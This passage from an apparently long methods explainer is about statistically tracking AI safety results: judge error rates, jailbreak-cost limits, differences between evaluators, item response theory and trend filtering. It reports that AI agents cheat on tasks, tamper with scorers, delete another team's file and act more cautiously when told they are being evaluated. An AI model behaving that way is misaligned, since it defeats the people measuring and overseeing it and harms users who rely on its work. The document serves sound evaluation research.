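The non-profit FAR.AI checked its automated judge for these errors. According to its methodology report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), five experts labelled whether each of 600 model responses gave detailed harmful help. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. The miss rate was 11% for cyber requests and 33% for biological ones, so it would be wrong to apply the same correction to every subject.

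The experts made mistakes too. They initially disagreed with the judge on 84 responses, and a second, blind review changed the experts' labels on 18 of them. For example, the judge had appeared to miss all five harmful responses from GPT-5.5, but the reviewers decided that none of the five was harmful. Because FAR.AI reviewed only the disagreements, any response that both the expert and the judge got wrong still counts as correct, so the true error rates may be somewhat higher.

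If evaluator X's judge had the same overall error rates, solving the equation for the true rate would change developer A's 12% to about 13% and its 5% to just under 4%. The first figure rises because missed cases slightly outnumber false alarms, while the second falls because nearly half of the apparent cheats would be false alarms. FAR.AI's 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 1.1% to 4.4%, which would put A's corrected final rate anywhere from under 1% to just over 5%, even if the observed 5% had no sampling error. A tracker should therefore give each error rate its own probability distribution, based on the labelled sample, and estimate it together with the true rate.

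If a tracker doesn't correct for judge error, a very safe model can never appear to cheat less often than the judge's false-alarm rate. A developer can also seem to improve when the evaluator switches to a judge that misses more. For the safest models, the miss rate may be impossible to check. FAR.AI's sample contained 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after review none was harmful, so the sample couldn't be used to estimate how often the judge misses harmful responses from those models.

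### Zero counts and readings that are only limits

When a test finds no cases in n independent trials, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper limit of 3/n for the true rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of finding no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 0 out of 20, the limit is about 15% (14% without the approximation). An evaluator needs about 300 trials with no cases to bring the limit down to 1%. OpenAI's 0% for Astra would put the upper limit at about 3% if it came from 100 independent trials, and about 0.3% if it came from 1,000.

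FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, contains many zeros of this kind. FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four models by searching for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. The indicator is the estimated cost of finding one, so a higher figure means stronger safeguards. The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost below $300 for Grok 4.5 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so for these two we know only that the estimated cost exceeds $14,200.

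The limit comes from the same reasoning as the rule of three. If 1,500 independently chosen attacks all fail, at most about 0.2% of such attacks work, so an attacker should expect to try at least 500 before finding one that does. Multiplying 500 by the cost of each attempt gives the minimum expected cost.

Statisticians call a reading like this right-censored. A tracker shouldn't enter it as $14,200, because that would make Fable 5 and Sol look equally strong and would turn a minimum into an estimate. Leaving it out would be worse, because the safest models would disappear from the data. The correct way is to use the probability that a reading would exceed the limit:

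contribution to the likelihood = P(reading > $14,200 | true cost)

The likelihood measures how well each possible true cost explains the reading. Suppose readings vary around the true cost by a factor of about three, or a standard deviation of 0.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. A true cost of $1,000 would then produce a reading above $14,200 about 1% of the time. That chance is 38% for $10,000, 96% for $100,000, and almost 100% for $1 million. The reading is strong evidence against $1,000 but barely distinguishes $100,000 from $1 million. Above the limit, the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior. If FAR.AI later spent twice as much on the search and again found nothing, the limit would rise even if the safeguards were unchanged, and a tracker that treated limits as values would show an improvement. If an evaluator publishes the number of failed attacks, entering that count directly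 is better, because the $14,200 is itself only a 95% limit.

*AI Security Leaderboard* covers four models in five subject areas, and 12 of its 20 results are limits. These include the biological results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models with weaker safeguards in the other subject areas. Judge error may be part of the reason. At a miss rate of 33%, an attack that worked on every biological request would score about 67% on average, below the three-quarters threshold. Unless FAR.AI corrected its judge's scores for missed cases, universal jailbreaks in biology could have gone undetected. Stronger biological safeguards would also explain the result, and we can't tell from the cost figures alone which explanation is right.

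The rule of three also assumes that the attacks are a random sample of those the model will face. FAR.AI chose its attacks, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that FAR.AI tested a representative set and deliberately held some back. Real attackers concentrate on whatever seems to work, and expert guidance increased the number of universal jailbreaks found for some models about tenfold. Many attacks also share components, so their failures aren't independent. If 1,500 related attacks carry the information of 300 independent ones, the upper limit on the success rate rises from 0.2% to 1%. The $14,200 limit therefore applies to someone who searches as FAR.AI did, and a skilled attacker could find a jailbreak for much less.

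### When the scoring rule matters more than the sample

Evaluators also have to decide how to count cheating runs when they calculate other indicators. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 48 and gets a passing score on 12 by cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 52% if it counts as success, and 45% if the evaluator discards those runs. The gap between 40% and 52% is larger than the margin of error for 100 tasks, which is about 10 points either way.

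The gap was far larger when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had previously tested with the same agent software. R&D World gives METR's three estimates:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon |
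|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and the tasks are the same. The 11.3-hour estimate falls outside the confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate because that interval accounts for chance variation under one scoring rule but not for the effect of changing the rule.

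Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that discarding the runs removed data from some of the most informative tasks. METR's tasks take people from a few minutes to a day, so an estimate of 71 or 270 hours requires extending the fitted curve far beyond them. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

A tracker should use the rule that the evaluator applied to earlier models, then repeat the analysis under the other rules to see whether its conclusions change. It should not average the three results, because the average would have no clear meaning. Even a consistent rule can mislead. If cheating always counts as failure, a model that cheats more will appear less capable, even if it could have completed the same tasks honestly. Sol's 11.3 hours is about the same as the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, but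 Sol cheated so much that this is weak evidence that the two are equally capable.

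## Putting different evaluators on one scale

METR could score Sol's cheating runs in three ways because it had the runs themselves. Someone comparing two evaluators usually has only their published totals, which come from different tasks and different definitions of cheating. A tracker can still estimate how much higher one evaluator's totals tend to be than the other's, as long as both have tested some of the same developers.

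### Estimating a house effect from overlapping tests

In the invented data, evaluator Y tested developer A in month 5 and found cheating on 20% of tasks. Evaluator X measured 12% in month 0 and 8% in month 9. If A's log-odds fell in a straight line between those dates, X would have measured about 9.6% in month 5. The same calculation works for Y's other tests of A and B:

| Developer and month | Y's reading | X's readings, interpolated | Gap in log-odds |
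|---|---|---|---|
| A, month 5 | 20% | 9.6% | 0.86 |
| A, month 14 | 12% | 6.0% | 0.76 |
| B, month 6 | 26% | 15.6% | 0.64 |

On average, the log-odds of cheating are about 0.75 higher in Y's results than in X's, so the odds are about 2.1 times as high. To put developer C on X's scale, the tracker subtracts 0.75 from the log-odds of Y's 15% (−1.73) and converts the result, −2.48, back to a rate of about 7.7%.

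The correction changes C's rank. In month 10, X's interpolated readings are about 7.5% for A and 12.9% for B. C's unadjusted rate of 15% would make it the worst of the three developers, but its adjusted rate is almost the same as A's.

Three gaps from small tests give only a rough estimate of the house effect. Each gap has a standard error of about 0.4 to 0.5, so real gaps would usually differ more than these do. The 95% interval for the average runs from about 0.2 to 1.3, and C's adjusted rate could be from about 2% to 24%. Most of that range comes from C's own test, which had only 20 tasks. If we knew the house effect exactly, the upper end would fall only to about 22%, so another test of C would help far more than a better estimate of the house effect.

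Interpolation also assumes that A's cheating rate changed gradually. If A released a new model in month 4, Y's test in month 5 is comparable only with X's test in month 9, and the gap becomes 1.06. If A released it in month 6, Y's test should instead be compared with X's test in month 0, and the gap is 0.61. Comparing two tests of the same model version requires no interpolation, which is one more reason to record exact versions.

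The overlap can be indirect. Suppose a third evaluator, Z, has tested C but not A or B. The tracker can compare Z with Y through C, then Y with X through A and B, but the errors from both comparisons add up. If an evaluator tests only models that nobody else has tested, a high rate could mean that the models are unsafe or that the test is strict, and no calculation can separate the two.

### Only differences between evaluators can be learned

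The data suggest that Y reads 0.75 higher than X, but X could be accurate and Y too high, or the reverse. The tracker therefore needs a convention to set the overall level:

| Convention | A, month 0 | A, month 17 | C, month 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's house effect is zero | 12.0% | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| The average house effect is zero | 16.6% | 7.1% | 10.8% |
| Y's house effect is zero | 22.5% | 10.1% | 15.0% |

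A improves by the same 0.95 log-odds in every row, but the levels roughly double from the top row to the bottom. Whether a claim such as "C cheats on fewer than 10% of tasks" holds therefore depends on the convention.

Pollsters often set the average house effect to zero, on the grounds that polling organisations make different mistakes that should partly cancel out. Jackman instead anchored his model to the election result, so he could also detect a lean that all the pollsters shared.

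With only a few AI evaluators, the average is a poor reference because it changes whenever one joins. If Z started publishing and its results were 1.5 log-odds above X's, C's estimate under this convention would rise from 10.8% to 15% without anyone retesting C. It's better to choose one evaluator with a long series and a stable test, set its house effect to zero, and label every estimate as a rate on that evaluator's scale.

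None of these conventions can reveal an error that all the evaluators share. Suppose X's and Y's judges each miss half of all cheating. Every published rate would be half the true rate, but X and Y would agree about as well as if their judges missed nothing. A third evaluator would help only if it didn't share the error, and it may well share it if it relies on a similar AI judge.

### Gray Swan and CheatBench

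Gray Swan and the Center for AI Safety have both published cheating rates for leading AI agents. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Center's test, which came out in September. The test has ten categories, including mathematical research, creative writing, board games and software engineering. Most of its environments give the agent a hard task it is meant to do honestly, along with a planted clue to a way of cheating.

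In one environment, the agent has to work out where someone took a photograph. The image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Noticing the metadata doesn't count as cheating, but trying to read the file does, even if the attempt fails. The overall score is the average of the ten category scores.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of build files, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

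Three models appear under exactly the same name in both sets of published results. The Gray Swan rates below are those reported by the news sites Fakti.bg and iAfrica:

| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11.2% | 7 | 1.08 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% | 12 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 77.9% | 27 | 1.22 |

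The largest gap is almost four times the smallest in percentage points, but only about twice the smallest in log-odds. A more direct way to compare the two scales is to predict each model's CheatBench score by adding the average gap for the other two models to its Gray Swan rate:

| Model | Actual CheatBench score | Predicted using percentage points | Predicted using log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 24% | 9.5% |
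| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 84% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 61% | 70% |

Log-odds do much better for Opus and Grok and somewhat worse for Gemini. Three models are too few to show which scale is right in general, but these results support using log-odds, especially for models that rarely cheat.

The average gap is 0.96 log-odds, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 1.8. CheatBench probably gives higher cheating rates than Gray Swan, but we don't know by how much. A constant house effect can't explain why Gemini cheats more than Grok in Gray Swan's results but slightly less in CheatBench, because adding the same amount to every model's score doesn't change their order. The reversal could be due to chance, since the two models are less than three points apart on CheatBench, or one test may suit one model better.

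Comparing different versions of a model can badly distort the estimated gap between evaluators. GPT-6 Astra scores 47% on CheatBench, while GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.8% in Gray Swan's evaluation. Treating them as the same model would give a gap of 4.7 log-odds and make CheatBench look far stricter than it is. Applying the gap from the three matched models instead converts Gray Swan's 0.8% to about 2% on CheatBench, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 10%. Even 10% is far below 47%, so OpenAI's newer model probably cheats less on tests like these, a conclusion that neither evaluator's published results could support alone.

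Exact names still don't guarantee identical conditions. Phan and colleagues ran each model in its developer's own agent software, then reran six in a general-purpose harness. The average cheating rate of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 41.6% to 96.6%, or by 3.7 log-odds, while GPT-6 Astra's fell from 51.7% to 49.2%. (These averages exclude sycophancy, which CheatBench measures in ordinary chats.) For Muse Spark, changing the software shifted the rate by far more than the estimated difference between the two evaluators. A tracker should therefore treat results from the same test run in different agent software as separate sources.

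### When two evaluators define cheating differently

A house effect is easiest to interpret when two evaluators measure the same behaviour with different strictness, but the behaviours that Gray Swan and CheatBench measure only partly overlap. Gray Swan counts deleting another team's file, while CheatBench mostly covers attempts to use reference material or forbidden help. Conversely, CheatBench includes sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which isn't cheating in the everyday sense.

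CheatBench's sycophancy score measures how far a model's probability estimates move towards the user's views or interests, as a share of the distance they could have moved, which isn't a rate. Without that category, the gaps for Opus, Gemini and Grok become about 1.1, 1.0 and 1.7 log-odds, and the average rises from 0.96 to about 1.3. The choice of categories to average can therefore change the estimated house effect by a third.

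Evaluators' results also depend on which tasks they use. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats in 62% of the mathematical research runs but never in five of the other categories. It would appear much less safe than other models to an evaluator who tested only mathematics and much safer to one who tested only creative writing, so no single house effect could correct for the choice of tasks.

The gap between two tests can also change as models become more capable. On CheatBench, an agent usually has to find the planted clue before it can cheat. Phan and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues than newer agents on matched tasks, and also cheated less often when they did find one. Part of the rise in cheating between generations therefore comes from agents getting better at finding clues. A test without hidden clues might show a smaller rise, and the house effect between the two tests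 would then drift as models improved.

When definitions differ this much, the tracker should give each evaluator its own indicator and allow the two indicators to be correlated. If it combines them anyway, it should let the gap between evaluators vary from model to model. The three gaps have a standard deviation of about 0.34 log-odds, which is a rough starting value for that variation.

### Item response theory

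Total scores hide the reason why two evaluators disagree. One may have harder tasks, or a few tasks on which particular models do badly. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, uses the result of every task to estimate the difficulty of each task together with a hidden trait of each test-taker. Here the test-takers are AI models and the trait is safety. The usual version is the two-parameter model:

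P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The hidden safety of the model is θ, the difficulty of the task is b, and a is the task's discrimination, or how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. When θ equals b, the exponent is zero and the chance of a safe response is 50%. The table shows three invented tasks and two models, one with θ = 0 and a safer one with θ = 1:

| Task | Model with θ = 0 | Model with θ = 1 |
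|---|---|---|
| Medium difficulty (b = 0), ordinary discrimination (a = 1) | 50% | 73% |
| Medium difficulty (b = 0), high discrimination (a = 3) | 50% | 95% |
| Very easy (b = −4), ordinary discrimination (a = 1) | 98% | 99% |

The second task is the most useful for judging which model is safer and the third is almost useless, but an ordinary percentage score weights all three equally.

In log-odds, the formula is a(θ − b). If every a is 1 and one evaluator's tasks are all 0.75 harder than another's, each model's log-odds of unsafe behaviour will be 0.75 higher with the first evaluator. This constant shift is a house effect, the special case in which the evaluators differ only in how hard their tasks are.

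Analysts estimate θ, a and b by finding the values that make the recorded results most probable. A task that even the safest models fail gets a high b, and a model that passes such tasks gets a high θ. Because the task parameters are the same for every model, two models can take different tasks and still receive scores on the same scale if other models have taken tasks from both sets.

These estimates are unstable when they come from few models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. They split the models in half, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and checked them in the other. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, those items kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination. Priors that pulled extreme values back raised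 this to 76%, and a tracker with a dozen models would need such priors even more.

The method can also make differences between very safe models look larger than the evidence warrants. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the items in one benchmark, but their θ values ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two of these models, with scores of 95.7% and 99.9%, were nearly five units apart. On the benchmark's 1,000 items, the first gave about 43 unsafe responses and the second gave one. The first model is clearly less safe on this test, but the second model's position on the scale is very uncertain, because one more unsafe response would have doubled its failure rate.

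Item response theory is probably most useful to a tracker as a cheap way to create overlap between evaluators' tests. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, about ten items, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to estimate the full score on several benchmarks, at 1–3% of the usual cost. Evaluators who can't afford to run each other's complete tests could run a short shared set on every model. But they would have to publish or exchange results for each item, and a widely known set could end up in training data.

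Detailed answers can also reveal that a model has changed. The researchers matched models behind 16 online access points to previously recorded answers, using 500 items for each, and correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. An evaluator could use the same method to check whether a model name still refers to the same system.

Other checks are designed to detect models that change their behaviour during a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When a model followed the instruction on only some items, its answers formed an improbable pattern, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. Checking for such patterns detected at least 80% of these runs and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models. When a model was cautious on every item, the same check detected only 35% of runs, because the model's answers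 resembled those of a genuinely safer model. Comparing the model's score with its own earlier score detected 84% of those runs. A model trained to deceive evaluators might be harder to detect than one that follows a prompt.

### Three factors instead of one safety score

The formula above gives each model a single θ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether this is reasonable by estimating a separate θ for each benchmark and looking for a smaller number of underlying traits, called factors, that would explain the correlations. They used the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%:

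- Refusal strictness covers HarmBench and two other sets of harmful requests. A benchmark of harmless requests that merely look harmful belongs to the same factor but points the other way, so models that refuse more of the harmful requests also tend to refuse more of the harmless ones.
- Truthfulness is almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.
- Contextual harm combines a benchmark of harmful requests with one about health questions. Its correlation with refusal strictness is 0.65.

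The evidence for a third factor is weaker than the evidence against a single factor. The researchers say they can't clearly decide between two factors and three, and one of their statistical tests favoured two. The two benchmarks behind the third factor, contextual harm, are also the only ones in the study that score answers by searching for specific strings of text. Some of their correlation may therefore come from the scoring method, in which case the third factor would partly be a house effect.

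Even with two factors, a simple average of safety benchmarks can mislead. Suppose a suite has three tests of refusing harmful requests and one of answering harmless ones. A developer makes its model refuse more of both kinds of request, so the model gains 10 points on each of the first three tests and loses 20 on the fourth. The average rises by 2.5 points because refusal counts three times. If each behaviour counted once, the average would fall by 5 points. The right weighting depends on how bad each kind of error is.

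A single score can still be useful for a narrow purpose if its weights are public. But a tracker meant to show whether models are becoming safer should estimate refusal and truthfulness separately, because a model's position on one barely predicts its position on the other. None of the eight benchmarks measures cheating by agents, so we can't assume that either factor predicts it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

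Linking also helps when tests go out of date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a version of the two-parameter formula to build the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general capability rather than safety. The index treats each benchmark as a single item with its own difficulty and slope, and gives each model one capability score. It can place old and new benchmarks on the same scale because some models have taken both.

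Suppose an early model, P, scores 20% on an old benchmark. A later model, Q, scores 80% on the old benchmark and 10% on a new one. An even later model, R, scores 60% on the new one. With both slopes equal to 1, Q is 2.8 log-odds above P, and R is 2.6 above Q. This puts R about 5.4 above P, although they have never taken the same test. The formula predicts that R would score about 98% on the old benchmark, which is too close to the maximum for that benchmark to measure R well.

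The same method could connect an old safety test to its replacement, but the link's accuracy depends on the models that took both tests, which here means Q. If Q's developer had trained it on questions from the old test, the new test would appear harder than it is and R would appear more capable than it is.

The slopes matter as much as the difficulties. If the new benchmark's slope is 0.5 instead of 1, the same scores place R above Q by 5.2, and progress appears to have nearly doubled in speed. Q took the new benchmark only once, so we can't estimate the slope from its result. Epoch needs results from several models on both benchmarks, and a poor estimate could make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't.

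### Scales without a natural unit

Even a perfect estimate of the slopes wouldn't give these scales a natural unit. A step from 100 to 110 on a capability index isn't necessarily the same amount of progress as a step from 140 to 150. Adding a constant to every score and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every score and difficulty and halving the slopes. These changes are harmless because neither can make steady progress look like acceleration.

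Stretching a scale unevenly can change whether progress appears to speed up. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 100, 110 and 130. Progress appears twice as fast in the second year. If we stretch the lower part of the scale and compress the upper part so that the scores become 100, 115 and 130, progress appears steady. The models stay in the same order, and if we redraw each benchmark's curve to match, the predicted results also stay the same. The usual formula uses the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark, which rules out the second version, but researchers choose that curve mainly because it is simple.

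Data can partly justify the choice of curve. If many benchmarks of very different difficulty fit the same curve closely, that is some evidence for the spacing it implies. An acceleration is also more believable if it appears in measures with familiar units, such as the length of tasks a model can complete. But anyone who reports an acceleration on an index should check whether it still appears under other reasonable curves.

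The same problem affects comparisons of safety progress. Developer A's cheating rate falls from 12% to 5%. Suppose another developer's falls from 50% to 40%. A improves more than twice as much in log-odds (0.95 against 0.41), but the other developer improves more in percentage points, with 100 fewer cheats per 1,000 tasks against A's 70. The number of cheats is the better measure of how much harm the developers have prevented, while log-odds remain the better scale for combining the readings.

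## Estimating one developer's trend

Once all the readings are on one scale, a tracker can combine those from different dates. Developer A has five readings over 17 months, and its measured cheating rate falls from 12% to 5%. Some of that fall is probably luck, so A's true rate is probably a little above 5%. The tracker's estimate of how far above depends on how much it assumes a developer can change from one month to the next.

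### The Kalman filter

In Jackman's trend model, the state takes a small random step each day. Statisticians call this a random walk. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the exact way to combine a random walk with new readings is the Kalman filter, which engineers also use to follow aircraft by radar. The filter keeps only two numbers, the current estimate m and its variance P (the square of its standard error). When a reading y arrives t months after the previous one, the filter goes through four steps:

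1. Predict the state. A random walk is as likely to rise as to fall, so the prediction is simply m.
2. Widen the uncertainty. The state may have moved since the last reading, so the variance grows to P + qt, where q is the variance of one month's change.
3. Weigh the new reading. Its weight is K = (P + qt) / (P + qt + R), where R is the reading's sampling variance.
4. Update. The new estimate is m + K(y − m), and its variance is (1 − K)(P + qt).

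For developer A, suppose q is 0.01 and all the values are in log-odds. The sampling variance of x cheats in n tasks is then roughly 1/x + 1/(n − x). The first reading, 12 out of 100, gives m = −1.99 and P = 0.095. By month 5, the variance has grown to 0.145. Evaluator Y's 20% has log-odds of −1.39, or −2.14 after the tracker subtracts Y's house effect of 0.75, and its sampling variance is 0.125. The weight is therefore 0.145/0.270, or 0.54. The estimate moves 54% of the way from −1.99 to −2.14 and ends at −2.07, a rate of 11.2%. The other readings work the same way:

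| Month | Prediction | Reading on X's scale | Weight of the reading | New estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 12.0% | 100% | 12.0% (6.9–20.0%) |
| 5 | 12.0% | 10.6% | 54% | 11.2% (7.1–17.3%) |
| 9 | 11.2% | 8.0% | 44% | 9.7% (6.2–14.8%) |
| 14 | 9.7% | 6.1% | 37% | 8.2% (5.0–13.0%) |
| 17 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 32% | 7.0% (4.3–11.1%) |

The final estimate is 7.0%, compared with 5% for the last raw reading. That reading accounts for 32% of the estimate. The earlier readings account for the rest, with shares falling from 25% for month 14 to 11% for month 0.

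The last test gets little weight, even though it has as many tasks as the first, because it found only five cheats. One more or one fewer would have changed the log-odds by about 0.2, compared with about 0.1 in the first test.

The filter treats Y's house effect as if we knew it exactly. Allowing for the uncertainty in the 0.75 widens the final interval a little, to about 4.2–11.5%. The formula for the sampling variance also divides by zero when a test finds no cheats. Bayesian software can avoid both problems by fitting the same random walk directly to the counts and estimating the house effects at the same time. A safety tracker has so few readings that the extra computing hardly matters.

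### Four misses in the same direction

All four readings after month 0 fell below the filter's predictions, each by less than one standard deviation. No single miss is surprising, but if the random-walk model were right, each reading would be equally likely to fall above or below its prediction, and all four would fall below only one time in 16. This is a weak sign that A is improving steadily. A random walk has no direction, so the filter's estimates would lag behind a steady decline.

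The simplest model with a direction is a straight line in log-odds. Fitted to the same readings, with more weight on the more precise ones, it slopes down by 0.056 a month. The two models differ somewhat about the present and a lot about the future:

| Trend model | Month 17 | Twelve months later |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 7.0% (4.3–11.1%) | 7.0% (3.1–14.9%) |
| Straight line | 5.2% (2.9–9.3%) | 2.7% (0.8–8.6%) |

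The line's slope means the odds of cheating halve about every 12 months. But the 95% interval for this halving time runs from about six months to about 25 years, so the readings barely show that there is a slope. Extending the line assumes that whatever reduced cheating so far will keep working at the same rate on models A hasn't built yet. It would put A's rate at about 0.2% in five years, which the five small tests don't support.

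Either estimate of the current level is defensible, and a tracker could reasonably report both. For next year's level, the random walk's wide interval better reflects the uncertainty. A common compromise lets the slope change slowly, so that the model can follow a steady decline and adjust when it ends. But this adds a second variance, for the changes in slope, and five readings are too few to estimate even the first.

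### How fast can the state move?

The monthly variance of 0.01 is an assumption. It means that a typical change over a year is about 0.35 in log-odds, which would take a developer from 7% to roughly 5% or 10%. Making the variance ten times smaller or larger gives quite different results:

| Monthly variance | Weight of the last reading | Month 17 | Twelve months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 16% | 8.4% (6.0–11.6%) | 8.4% (5.7–12.2%) |
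| 0.01 | 32% | 7.0% (4.3–11.1%) | 7.0% (3.1–14.9%) |
| 0.1 | 68% | 5.5% (2.7–10.8%) | 5.5% (0.6–36%) |

If the variance is small, the tracker allows for little change in A, so it averages over nearly all the readings. If the variance is large, the estimate depends mostly on the latest test, and the forecast for next year is too wide to be useful.

Jackman could estimate the size of the daily change because he had 66 polls. A's readings don't come close to ruling out any of the three variances. Based on the filter's predictions, the readings are about 1.4 times as probable with a variance of 0.01 as with 0.001, and about 2.4 times as probable as with 0.1. If we considered the three variances equally likely before seeing the readings, we would then give them probabilities of about 33% for 0.001, 47% for 0.01 and 19% for 0.1.

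A's readings leave the trend uncertain because sampling noise is large relative to the real change between them. With a monthly variance of 0.01, the real change between two of A's readings has a variance of 0.03 to 0.05, while the sampling variances run from 0.09 to 0.21. Larger or more frequent tests would help, but testing the same model on the same 100 tasks every week would mostly repeat the same errors. In the meantime, a tracker should put a prior on the monthly variance and average over the plausible values, rather than choose one value by how the chart looks.

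### Filtering and smoothing

The estimates in the first table are filtered, meaning that each uses only the readings up to that date. Smoothing revises the earlier estimates using later readings. For month 9, the filtered estimate is 9.7% and the smoothed one is 8.3%, with a 95% interval of 5.7–12.0%. For month 0, the estimate drops from 12.0% to 10.2%, because the low readings that followed suggest that the first was somewhat too high. The estimate for month 17 stays at 7.0%, since there are no later readings.

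A seems to have improved less in the smoothed estimates, which fall by about three percentage points, than in the filtered ones, which fall by five. The smoothed figure is the better account of what happened. Filtered estimates are better for judging a past decision, because they show what anyone could have known at the time.

Smoothing also revises earlier estimates whenever a new reading arrives. Readers who saw 9.7% for month 9 and later see 8.3% may suspect that someone has tampered with the data, so a tracker should keep dated copies of its estimates.

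### Smooth curves, steps and shocks

A Gaussian process replaces the monthly steps with a rule for how strongly the states at any two dates are correlated. The random walk is a special case. A common choice sets the correlation between states d months apart to exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ determines how quickly the curve can bend. If ℓ is six months, states three months apart have a correlation of 0.88, and states a year apart have a correlation of 0.14.

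The method gives smooth curves and handles irregular dates well, but its forecasts return to a long-run average that the analyst has to supply. If that average is 8.7%, the weighted mean of A's readings, the forecast for next year is close to 8.7%. So one reasonable model predicts that A's cheating rate will fall, another that it will stay the same, and a third that it will rise.

A smooth curve also poorly describes a developer whose models change mostly at releases. A step model holds the state constant between releases and allows a jump at each one. In the Kalman filter, this means setting the process variance to zero in ordinary months and to a large value in release months.

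Suppose A released a new model in month 7. If the release could have changed the cheating rate by any amount, earlier readings can't help estimate the new model's rate. The tracker therefore pools only the last three readings, as if they came from one larger test, and estimates the rate at 6.5% (4.1–10.0%). Its estimate for the old model is 11.4%, and the probability that the new model cheats less is about 97%. If the release was in month 12 instead, only two readings belong to the new model, and its estimated rate is 5.5% (3.1–9.8%). Knowing the exact release date therefore matters about as much as doing a good deal of extra testing.

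Poll aggregators have also dealt with sudden jumps. The Irish Polling Indicator combines polls of Ireland's parties. Over nine general elections from 1989 to 2024, its estimates missed the actual vote shares by an average of 1.23 percentage points. Its basic model is a random walk with house effects, much like Jackman's. It had only about seven polls a year for the late 1980s, so its intervals rightly widened between polls.

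The random walk did badly when opinion changed overnight. In September 2008, the Irish government guaranteed the debts of the country's banks, and support for Fianna Fáil, the main governing party, fell from 36% to 26% in one company's polls. The model spread the drop over a longer period, because a high poll followed by a low one looks a lot like noise. A modified version lets the analyst mark the days of major events. On those days, the model multiplies the usual size of the daily step by a factor it estimates from the polls. This version estimated Fianna Fáil's support at about 34% before the guarantee and just under 30% the day after.

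Marking a day doesn't force a jump, because the factor stays close to one if the polls before and after are similar. The two versions eventually gave almost the same estimates again, so the choice mattered most in the weeks when people most wanted an answer. A safety tracker could mark releases and known changes to a model's safeguards in the same way. The analyst has to choose the dates before looking at the readings, because marking a date where the readings moved uses the same evidence twice.

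### Four curves through METR's data

More data doesn't necessarily settle the choice of trend model. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that a model completes half the time, form one of the longest series in AI evaluation. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* is a Bayesian reanalysis of that series. It uses item response theory to estimate each model's ability, and then fits four different curves to ability over time. All four fit the data about equally well. They disagree about when models will complete much longer tasks half the time:

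| Curve for ability | Tasks that take a person one month | Tasks that take a person 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth in task length) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (accelerating growth) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating (growth levels off) | Almost never | Almost never |

The three curves that keep rising give dates ten months apart for the nearer target and more than two and a half years apart for the farther one. The analysis also included a curve that goes to infinity at a definite date. The posterior for that date was the same as the prior, so the data contained no information about it. Someone who reports only one of these curves, with a narrow interval, is mostly reporting the assumption that the trend has that shape.

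An error in a trend's level matters less for forecasts when the trend is moving fast. The reanalysis estimated that METR's 80% horizons (the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time) were about ten times too high. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar Bayesian model gave values about twice as high as METR's, so the true level is still very uncertain. But if task length doubles every 4.3 months, as the straight-line version estimates, a tenfold error shifts a forecast date by only about 14 months. This is little help in tracking cheating rates, because people usually want to know the level itself.

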